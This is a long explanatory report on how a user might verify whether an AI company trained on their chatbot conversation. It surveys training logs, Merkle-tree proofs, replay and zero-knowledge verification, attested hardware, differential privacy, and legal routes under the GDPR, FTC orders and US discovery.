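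De La Torre withdrew the suit nine days after filing it. Eli Wade-Scott, a managing partner at Edelson, said that LinkedIn "has shown us evidence that it did not use their private messages" (Stempel, 2025, *LinkedIn Lawsuit Over Use of Customer Data for AI Models Is Dismissed*). A LinkedIn vice president wrote, "We never did that."

The public has not seen the evidence. Edelson PC's *Notice of Dismissal Without Prejudice* (2025) gives no reasons and has no attachments. It relies on a rule that lets a plaintiff withdraw early in a case without a judge's approval, so no court assessed what LinkedIn had shown. "Without prejudice" means De La Torre could sue again. Neither Wade-Scott's statement nor LinkedIn's describes the evidence, which may have been a list of data sources, program code, a sworn statement or something else.

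The withdrawal is still fairly good evidence for LinkedIn's account, because the lawyers who accepted that account had just publicly accused the company and gained nothing obvious by backing down. Other LinkedIn users have to rely on those lawyers' judgement.

LinkedIn's claim was also easier to prove than a chatbot company's would be in a dispute over the heron chat. If LinkedIn's training pipeline never read from the message database, it used nobody's messages, and a complete list of the pipeline's sources would show this. A company that trains on some users' chats can't rule out a particular chat this way, so it has to check whether that conversation was used.

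Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and cybersecurity specialist quoted in CPO Magazine, thought that collecting outside evidence of such training should not normally be technically complex. Membership tests on ordinary chats have given weak results, which suggests that he was too optimistic.

### What a log can miss

Derived data is the most likely gap in a company's records. For example, Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 conversations from WildChat's public release for WildBench, a set of test questions that developers use to compare models, not to train them. A search of the training data would miss this use.

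Logs also contain ordinary errors. Zhao and colleagues give the size of the released dataset as 1,039,785 conversations in one place and 1,009,245 in another. They also had to reconstruct the conversations from 2.7 million separate exchanges by matching text, IP addresses and browser details, which could occasionally join two people's chats or split one person's chat in two. A company that processes far more data, under deadlines and with several teams copying files, is likely to make more mistakes.

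How much an absence from the log is worth depends on what the log leaves out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company used the heron chat. If the log records 95% of all uses, at random, and the chat isn't there, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.55%.

Now suppose that in half of all uses, a conversation serves only as a source for synthetic data, which the log never records, and that the log still captures 95% of the other uses. It then misses 52.5% of all uses, so finding no entry for the heron chat lowers the chance that it was used only to about 5.5%. The company can't tell from the log alone which case applies. It could have auditors pick some conversations from the training files, and some synthetic ones, and try to trace each back to its source. If many of the sources have no log entry, the missing entry for the heron chat is only weak evidence that the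 chat wasn't used.

A company could also alter the log after a complaint, or write a false one from the start. Publishing a commitment to the log at the time of training would expose later changes, but not entries that were already false.

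## Cryptographic proofs and guarantees about a training run

A company could publish a commitment to one dataset and train on another. To convince a user who doesn't trust it, the company would have to prove whether the heron chat is in the committed data and that the deployed model was trained only on that data. The second proof is much harder than the first, which takes little computation as long as the text is unchanged.

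### Proving that a chat is in a dataset, or isn't

The basic tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. A company can therefore commit to a text by publishing its hash. To stop outsiders from guessing a short text and checking the guess against the hash, the company can add a secret random number to the text before hashing.

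With a single hash of the whole dataset, the company would have to reveal everything to prove that one chat is in it. A Merkle tree avoids this. Take four chats, A, B, C and D, where B is the heron chat. The company hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs:

h_AB = H(h_A, h_B), h_CD = H(h_C, h_D), root = H(h_AB, h_CD).

It publishes only the root. To prove that the heron chat is in the dataset, it gives the user h_A and h_CD. The user hashes their own copy to get h_B, combines it with h_A to get h_AB, combines that with h_CD, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, the chat was in the committed data. For n chats, the proof takes about log₂ n hashes, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains. In a dataset of a million chats, proving that one is included takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

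To prove that a chat is absent, the company can sort the chats by hash before it builds the tree. Suppose the four hashes are 12, 37, 81 and 94, and the heron chat's hash is 58. The company proves that 37 is in second place and 81 in third. If the list is in order, nothing lies between them, so the heron chat isn't there. But a dishonest company could have put 58 in fourth place, so somebody has to check that the whole list is in order. A sparse Merkle tree removes this problem by giving every possible hash its own place and leaving most places empty. The company then proves that place 58, the only place the heron chat could be, is empty. *CoSMeTIC* (2026) uses such trees for clinical data, with proofs of both inclusion and exclusion.

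Proofs of absence can leak information about other people's chats. The user must be able to work out the chat's place from its text alone, so the company can't add a secret random number to each chat. Someone who receives the hashes of neighbouring chats could therefore test guesses at what other people wrote. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) outlines a tree that could prove absence without revealing anything about the other entries.

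A more serious problem is that a hash matches only identical text. If the company replaces one name in the heron chat with "[NAME]", or adds a single space to mislead the user, the new hash has no visible relation to the old one. The company could then truthfully prove that the user's version is absent while training on the altered version.

Hashing short overlapping passages is one partial remedy. A 200-word message contains 193 eight-word passages, and masking a one-word name changes at most eight of them, so at least 185 would still match. A thorough paraphrase, or a synthetic conversation based on the chat, might not match any. To cover those cases, the company would have to commit to the original chat when collecting it, and to a log that links the chat to every later version.

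### Replaying the training run

The root binds the trainer only to the dataset it committed to, which may not be the one it used. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* incorrectly states that the root binds the trainer to the exact dataset used.

Jia and colleagues proposed a way to connect the two in 2021, which they called proof of learning. During training, the company regularly saves the model's parameters, along with the data and settings it used between one checkpoint and the next. A checker loads a checkpoint θᵢ, repeats the training step g on the logged data xᵢ, and accepts the step if

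d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ τ,

where d is the distance between two sets of parameters and τ is a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Repeating every step would mean training the model again, so the checker usually repeats only some. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that a data trust could use this method to check that a developer trained on nothing but the trust's data, but warns that developers may be reluctant to reveal their weights and training records.

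*Verde* (2025) has several servers run the same training program. If their results differ, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation, which a referee can check. Its software makes results identical, bit for bit, across different hardware, so the referee doesn't have to allow for small numerical differences. The method at least doubles the computation needed for training.

### Logs that leave out a disputed example

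A log can pass the replay test and still be false. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) showed in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* that a model's owner could produce a plausible log that omitted an example the model had trained on. This was possible for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The logs are plausible because training on other examples can often produce almost the same changes to the parameters.

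A log without the heron chat therefore doesn't prove that the company didn't train on it, even if every step replays correctly. Kong and colleagues argue that a model's owner could use such a log to rebut a correct result from a membership test. It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots, because they tested only image classifiers with fewer than 6 million parameters.

The method fails for outliers, since nothing else in the data has a similar effect on the model. A company would probably find it easier to explain away a chat about bicycle tyres than one about the heron rule, if the rule is as unusual as its inventor thinks. If a forged log shows that other data could have produced nearly the same model, the disputed example wasn't essential to it. But the log doesn't measure the example's influence, because it was put together to match the finished model and doesn't show what the original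 run would have produced without the example.

Thudi and colleagues had introduced the underlying idea in an argument about machine unlearning, which means removing the effect of someone's data from a trained model. If training with or without a person's data can produce nearly the same parameters, nobody can tell from the parameters whether the company removed that data's effect. A company could leave the model unchanged and present a log in which the data never appeared. A user who asks for deletion therefore needs separate evidence of what the company did.

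### Committing before training starts

A company has far fewer ways to fabricate a training log if it must commit to the details of the run in advance. Under *OVIG* (2026), for example, the company publishes the training rules and the Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset before training begins.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, go further by making the order of the data depend on the data itself. The company hashes every item and calculates a random seed,

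s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where r is a 32-bit number that lets the company run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed determines both the model's starting parameters and the order in which it trains on the items. If the company later deletes the heron chat from its declared dataset, the seed changes, and the new dataset requires a completely different order. The saved checkpoints won't fit that order. The company could try other values of r, but there are only about 4 billion, far too few to find a matching order for a million chats. The team says that this rules out the forged logs known at the time.

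Fixing the starting parameters also matters, because a company could otherwise train on secret data, present the result as its random starting point, and log only the training that followed.

Choi and colleagues also test whether the model trained on the declared data. A model's loss on a text usually falls most just after it trains on that text, so the checker looks for this drop at the expected checkpoint. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, the test could detect when the company had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment. The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any steps that the checker repeats.

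This doesn't detect a secret addition, because the checker can't look for a text that nobody has declared. A company could commit to a dataset without the heron chat, follow the required order, and secretly add the chat to one batch. Only repeating the training step for that batch could expose it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check that uses much less compute than retraining is nearly certain to miss a few items' difference between the declared dataset and the real one. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the company can't commit to answers that the model hasn't generated yet. It could cover a reward model trained on a fixed set of users' ratings, but not the later stage in which the company uses that reward model to train the chatbot.

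*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a faster system that builds a signed record during training. For each update, it stores a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after, and it replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. Checkers can then test whether a given text, or a fragment of it, was in the training data. The system almost always detected secret additions, removals and substitutions of a size that had been enough to poison a model in earlier experiments.

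Secret use of a single chat is much harder to catch by replaying updates. If the company used the heron chat in only one update, replaying 1% of the updates has a 1% chance of including it. If the company made 300 synthetic conversations from the chat and used each in a different update, the chance of replaying at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Replay is therefore more likely to expose heavy secret use, which is also more likely to have changed the model.

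The system's guarantee against false claims that a text was left out applies only when the checker can see the training data, which ChatGPT's users can't. Its fast version also relies on a disguised program on the company's machines, and assumes that the company can't copy or alter it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay usually requires the company to show somebody its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, because it convinces a checker that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The company commits to its data and weights, expresses a training step as a list of equations, and proves that the committed numbers satisfy all of them.

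Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the step because the verifier can use random tests. For example, to check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, the verifier can pick a random vector v and compare Cv with A(Bv). This is quicker than multiplying the matrices again, and a wrong product is very unlikely to pass. Zero-knowledge proofs apply similar tests to numbers that stay hidden.

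Producing the proof takes the most computation. In a comparison of earlier systems in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached models with 13 billion parameters by proving only the training of a small LoRA add-on. For one of these models, proving a single training example took 249 seconds, and producing the necessary commitments took another 554 seconds.

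At that rate, proving one pass over the 100,000 WildChat conversations that Ai2 used as example answers would take about two and a half years on one GPU (the type of chip that trains these models). Splitting the work among 1,000 GPUs would cut that to about 22 hours. A large company could afford that, but proving a commercial training run would take longer, because it involves far more data and usually changes all the parameters. The proof would also cover only the fine-tuning, so the heron chat could still have been in the data used to train the original model.

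*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also proves the training of small add-ons, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, and ties the steps to the Merkle root of the dataset. It combines the step proofs into one that a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds. *ZKPROV* (2025) reduces the work further by linking a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step. That may be enough for a hospital that wants to know its model was trained on approved records. A user who suspects the company secretly added a chat to the training data probably needs a proof of the steps.

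Liang and colleagues' method covers only the finished model, not its training. The company commits to the model, a checker chooses some text, and the company proves the model's loss on it. They estimate that the proof takes 131 seconds for 512 tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model, based on timings of the main components. The proof doesn't show which data the model trained on, but it could give users a reliable loss for their own text, which they normally lack. Someone who had planted one of 1,000 possible marks could ask for the loss on all of them and run the rank test. Proving each loss separately would take about 36 hours.

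The user also needs to know that the model in the proof is the one they talk to, since a company could prove facts about one model and deploy another. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a separate type of proof for this, which shows that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input.

### Attested hardware

Secure hardware is much faster, but users have to trust its manufacturer. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator can't read or alter through ordinary software. When the environment starts, the hardware measures the software inside and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This process, called attestation, now covers GPUs as well as ordinary processors, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

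*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU to produce signed evidence about training. The protected software hashes each record when loading it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on order, since training usually shuffles the data. The hardware then signs a statement covering the program, the data and the resulting model. If a company added the heron chat, the combined hash would no longer match the declared dataset's hash.

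The measurements slowed full training of a 124-million-parameter model by at most 5.6% and LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model by at most 1.4%. These figures exclude the overhead of the secure hardware itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts that overhead at under 7% when an 8-billion-parameter model answers questions and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter model, but gives no figure for training.

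Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly and that nobody physically tampers with it. They also leave it to other defences to stop attacks that infer secret keys from a chip's behaviour. If the company keeps the machines in its own data centre, it is best placed to tamper with them, and it is also the party that users distrust. Somebody must also inspect the attested program, because the signature would be equally valid if the program quietly generated extra training data from users' chats.

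The table compares the largest models and the costs in these studies.

| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Cost | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, zero-knowledge | 10 million | 882 seconds per step | Each step used the committed data |
| Liao and colleagues, zero-knowledge | 13 billion, add-on only | 803 seconds per example | Each fine-tuning step was correct |
| Liang and colleagues, zero-knowledge | 13 billion | 131 seconds per 512 tokens | The finished model's loss on a chosen text |
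| Liu and Sharma, signed record | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | No large undeclared change to the data |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues, hardware | 124 million, full training | Up to 5.6% more time | The program and data used, if the hardware is sound |
| Same | 8 billion, add-on only | Up to 1.4% more time | Same |

Attested hardware seems the most practical option for a company that wants to prove its account of training soon, because it adds little overhead and the evidence covers every record. All of these methods still depend on the company's own declaration of its data. If the declared dataset contains synthetic conversations based on the heron chat, even a perfect proof of training will confirm only that the model trained on them and won't show where they came from.

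### Differential privacy

A company can also limit in advance how much any one person's data could matter. This is the aim of differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. A training process A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and for any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The unit might be a passage, a document or everything from one user. A smaller ε means the trained model can reveal less about whether a unit was in the data. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

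To train a model this way, the company calculates a separate gradient for each unit and shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how much one unit can change the model. Before updating the parameters, it adds random noise to the sum of the gradients to hide most of each unit's remaining effect.

If we ignore δ, the definition limits how much anyone can learn about membership, even with the model's weights and an ideal test. Evidence from the model can multiply or divide the odds that a unit was in the training data by at most e^ε, which is about 7.39 when ε = 2. For someone who starts with a 1% estimate, or odds of 1 to 99, the evidence can raise the odds to at most 7.39 to 99, a probability of 6.9%, or lower the probability to about 0.14%. But a user who has other evidence and starts at 50% could still reach 88%.

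The same limit applies to influence as defined earlier, so the difference in log-probability can't exceed ε. If the chat is one unit, ε is 2, and a model trained without the heron chat would suggest the heron rule in 1% of its answers, averaged over the randomness of training, then training on the chat can raise that figure to 7.4% at most. This limit is the closest thing to a general proof that a conversation had little effect, because it covers every possible question, not just those someone thought to test.

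The limit applies whether or not the company used the chat, so it can't show which happened. It also makes any use harder to detect. At a false positive rate of 1%, no membership test could detect more than about 7.4% of the units in the training data.

*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pre-trained entirely with differential privacy, at ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, which Google formed by packing short documents together and splitting long ones. Some documents entered the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units.

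The guarantee covers a single sequence, but a user's chats can fill many. For k sequences, the limit on the odds grows to e^(kε). If a 3,000-token chat filled three sequences, ε for the whole chat would be 6, and a 1% estimate could rise to 80%. For a user whose chats filled 100 sequences, ε would be 200, which is no practical limit. These are worst cases, and the real effect could be far smaller, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that. To protect a user, the company would have to treat all of that user's chats as one unit, which normally takes more noise or more data.

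Google found no sign of memorisation when it tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some text. But the protection made the model less capable. It scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Google judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

The guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used the method. *VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning doesn't protect the data from pre-training. Likewise, if a company pre-trained a model with differential privacy and then fine-tuned it on users' chats in the ordinary way, those chats would have no protection.

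Users still have to take the company's word that it shortened the gradients and added the noise. Researchers have proved this cryptographically for a model with 41,000 parameters, but Liang and colleagues report that the proof took 100 hours. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a less demanding check, in which secure hardware adds the noise and updates the model while an ordinary GPU calculates the gradients. The secure hardware recalculates a random sample of the GPU's work to catch errors or cheating.

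## What regulators, courts and outside auditors can establish

A company can refuse most of a user's requests for information about its training data, but regulators and courts can compel it to produce records, run searches and answer questions. They seldom ask whether a conversation changed a model, because most of the relevant laws concern whether the company was allowed to collect, share or use the data. Outside auditors usually have no such powers and depend on the access a company or regulator gives them.

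### Asking the company under the GDPR

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company whether it processes their personal data. If it does, they can get a copy of the data and learn the purposes it is used for, who receives it and how long the company plans to keep it. The company normally has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. Training a model is one such purpose, so the inventor of the heron rule could ask whether the company used the chat for training. The GDPR doesn't mention training runs, and a company could argue that it doesn't have to name the models it trained.

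Two 2023 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make the right of access to personal data more useful. In *Österreichische Post*, the court held that people can generally learn who received their data, not just the type of recipient. In *Pankki S*, it held that a bank's customer could learn when and why staff had looked at the customer's data, though not normally which employees. Since OpenAI says it logs access by staff and contractors, a European user has good grounds to ask when reviewers opened their chats and which firms employed them.

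Access requests can fail because companies separate chats from accounts. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it cannot identify a person in its data doesn't have to collect more information just to answer a request. The right of access then does not apply unless the person supplies information that identifies them. A user who kept a copy of the heron chat could give the company its wording to search for.

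Little is public about how companies have answered such requests, and the known disputes mostly concern text from the web. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mentions two complaints against OpenAI over false personal details. Both complainants also objected to OpenAI's answers to access requests. In Poland, the security researcher Łukasz Olejnik alleged that the answers left out information about training. In Austria, the privacy group noyb alleged that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the data it held on the person, where that data came from or who received it.

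ChatGPT's export tool gives users a copy of their chats, and past exports have included a file of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That file could show that a rating had made a chat eligible for training despite an opt-out, but not whether OpenAI selected the chat.

### Whether the model itself holds personal data

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when a company has processed it unlawfully. If the company can find a chat in a dataset, erasing the chat is simple. Whether the right extends to a finished model depends on whether the model contains personal data.

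Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if, for every person in the data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data from the model or that the model would reveal it in answer to a query. The EDPB says regulators should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

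The company has to provide the evidence. The EDPB lists documents that regulators should look for, including risk assessments, descriptions of each data source, and reports on who tested the model and how. These tests can include membership inference and attempts to extract training text. Passing them shows only that the model resists those particular attacks. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the company's measures worked, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

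A regulator asking whether a model reveals anything about its training data has an easier question to answer than a user asking whether it trained on a particular chat. Suppose the company hands over 10,000 chats it trained on and 10,000 similar ones it didn't, and a membership test flags 1,500 of the first group and 500 of the second. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the model does reveal something about its training data. But a quarter of the flagged chats were never used, and the test missed 85% of those that were. The regulator could reasonably reject a claim that the model is anonymous, but still couldn't tell from the test whether the model trained on the heron chat.

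The EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, even if the company unlawfully trained it on a user's chat. The regulator could still punish the unlawful training, but the model would contain no personal data to erase.

If a company has broken the law, regulators can order it to erase part of a dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. The order has to be proportionate, and the regulator can take into account whether the company could retrain the model instead. One person's chat would probably not justify deleting a model that millions of people use. The EDPB also suggests that companies voluntarily let people report apparent memorisation and explain how to reproduce it. This would help a user who has found a passage of their own in a model's answers, but not one who has noticed only a resemblance.

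### De-identified chats and EDPS v SRB

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, limits a company's ability to argue that a chat stops being personal data once the company has removed the name. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning without the information needed to identify the writers. The SRB hadn't told the writers that it would share their comments with Deloitte.

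The court held that a personal opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it, so a regulator needn't analyse its content or effects to show that it relates to them. It also held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the writer. But it found that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects the data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them, not on whether a later recipient can.

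The case arose under a regulation for EU institutions. The ruling should also apply to companies, because the regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes.

Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily, in which contractors read ChatGPT conversations without seeing usernames. On this reading, OpenAI had to inform the user when it collected the chat, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote the prompt. That follows from the ruling, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI failed to inform users. When 404 Media asked where the company tells users that people may read their chats, OpenAI didn't answer. After publication, it pointed to a help page, and a regulator would have to decide whether that page was clear enough.

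The ruling is less helpful to a user who wants to know what happened to a chat afterwards. If the company has removed every link between the heron chat and its author, and can't restore it, the training copy may no longer be personal data even for the company. The user could then have no right to find out whether the company trained on the chat, even if they had a right to be told about training in advance.

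### What regulators can inspect

European regulators can demand any information they need for an investigation, carry out audits, and access a company's premises and equipment. They could order a company to search its training data for the heron chat, or to disclose how often it selects conversations. A user can ask for this by filing a complaint, which is free, but the regulator decides how far to investigate.

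A regulator's investigation can establish how a company handled users' chats. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator reported that the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. It also found that DeepSeek had trained on prompts without letting users opt out. DeepSeek added an opt-out during the inquiry. These findings described how the company treated its users in general.

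Italy's case against OpenAI was also about general practice. The Italian data protection authority, Garante Privacy (the Garante), fined OpenAI 15 million euros in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. According to Constantin, nine million euros of the fine were for processing data without an adequate legal basis. The Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't shown that it had identified a legal basis for training before starting it. The other alleged breaches concerned OpenAI's privacy policy, its lack of age checks, a data breach it hadn't reported to the Garante, and an earlier information campaign it hadn't carried out.

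On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The court rejected this and held that the Garante should have transferred to Ireland any case it had not yet decided.

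The court ruled on only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law. The court therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the Garante's allegations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take them up.

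Even if the fine had stood, no user would have learned whether OpenAI trained on their chats. The Garante only needed to prove that OpenAI was training on personal data without having documented a legal basis, which it could do without identifying any particular conversation.

As of March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum knew of no other final decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. Regulators have achieved more through pressure. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and introduced an opt-out from training. In 2024, Ireland's regulator took the social network X to court over training Grok on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both companies changed what they promised to do with users' data, but users still need someone to check that the companies keep those promises.

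### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than European regulators in one respect, by requiring companies to delete models. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop facial recognition, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

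Everalbum's use of the photos to develop the models was enough for the FTC's order. The FTC didn't have to show what any person's photos had contributed, or that the models would have been worse without them. A 2022 settlement required the weight-loss company WW to destroy algorithms derived from data it had allegedly collected from children without parental consent. In 2023, the FTC required Amazon's camera company Ring to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had allegedly reviewed unlawfully.

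All three companies settled, so the orders are not court findings that the allegations were true. The FTC doesn't appear to have imposed such an order on the maker of a major chatbot. If it did, a user would learn that the company had built the model partly with improperly obtained data, but would still need a search to find out whether that data included their own chat.

The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and xAI, to explain, among other things, how they use personal information from conversations with their chatbots. The FTC can publish general findings from the answers, but it doesn't use them to tell individual users what happened to their chats.

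### Public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, released in July 2025, has sections for public datasets, private datasets, data collected from the web, user data and synthetic data. In the user data section, developers state whether they trained on people's interactions with their models or their other services, and give a general description of those services. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

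California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary covers, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, when the data was collected, and whether it includes personal information or synthetic data.

Both documents describe categories of data rather than individual chats like the one in which the heron rule was invented. If a summary lists consumer chats from 2025 as training data, any of hundreds of millions of chats from that year may have been included. A summary is more informative when it rules out a whole category. If a developer states that it used no user data for a certain model, that covers the heron chat too, and a false statement could bring penalties. The statement might still allow indirect uses, such as synthetic conversations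 based on chats, unless the developer explains where its synthetic data came from.

### What a court can order

In a US civil case, discovery lets each side require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, though the judge can limit it if the burden is out of proportion to the case. A claimant could ask for the company's provenance log, a search of its training data, and testimony from an employee who knows how the company selects chats. Before discovery, the complaint usually has to survive a motion to dismiss, so it must state facts that make the claim plausible.

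The claimant then has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which is a much less demanding standard than researchers use. In the earlier example of a membership test, the heron chat's loss was 3.3 times as likely if the model had trained on the chat as if it hadn't. If other evidence already put the probability of training at 25%, that result would raise it to 52%, just enough to meet the standard. If other evidence put it at 1%, the result would raise it to only 3%. The claimant would also have to defend the 3.3 figure, because US judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. An outsider usually can't measure that rate for a membership test on an ordinary chat.

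Discovery therefore helps a claimant more than a better test would. If a company destroys relevant records to keep them from the other side, a judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to the company. Courts in continental Europe offer much less discovery, so the right of access matters more there.

The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft shows that a US court can make an AI company preserve users' conversations and hand them over. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. That duty ended for new conversations on 26 September 2025. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones, but a more senior judge upheld the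 order in January 2026.

The newspapers wanted the conversations to study what ChatGPT wrote, including how often it reproduced their articles. The sample doesn't show which conversations OpenAI trained on. If OpenAI held 40 billion conversations (an invented figure), a given chat would have had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in the sample, and the user would probably never know whether it was included. Individual users asked to join the case to protect their privacy, but the judge refused.

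In discovery, OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on isolated machines. In November 2024, the newspapers told the court that they had spent over 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased some of their results. They didn't allege that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested. A user with a dated copy of a chat could request the same kind of search, which would take far less time because they would be looking for one text instead of millions of articles.

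### The 2026 suits over users' chats

Several suits filed in 2026 concern what OpenAI did with its users' conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent and that OpenAI therefore misled them about privacy. OpenAI has acknowledged that it uses human reviewers, so the dispute will probably be about what it told users and whether they agreed. OpenAI's access log could show whether anyone opened these two users' chats, if it records whose chats were opened.

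In another case, a user claims that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI replied in August that she had consented through its terms of use and privacy policy, which mention disclosure to third parties. Here too, a dated copy of the terms may matter more to the outcome than any technical test.

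A mother from Hawaii filed *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, case 3:26-cv-11781, in federal court in San Francisco on 13 October 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data*). The case centres on the allegation that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*). The plaintiff argues that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law, and asks for a declaration to that effect, repayment of the company's unjust gains, and an equity stake (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data*). The two children in the case are 12 and 16 and began using ChatGPT in early 2026, so any model whose training had finished by then can't have used their chats.

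The day after that filing, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They accuse the company of various illegal practices, many similar to what states had earlier alleged against Meta. These remain allegations. The lawsuit against LinkedIn over private messages ended within days, once the company showed the lawyers its evidence, which is a reason not to treat a complaint about training as proof that it happened.

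The table shows what different claims would require as a matter of evidence. The last two are hypothetical.

| Claim | What the evidence has to show | Is influence on a model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers read chats without consent | Disclosure to reviewers | No |
| OpenAI passed queries to Meta and Google | Disclosure to those companies | No |
| OpenAI trained on children's chats without valid consent | Use in training | No |
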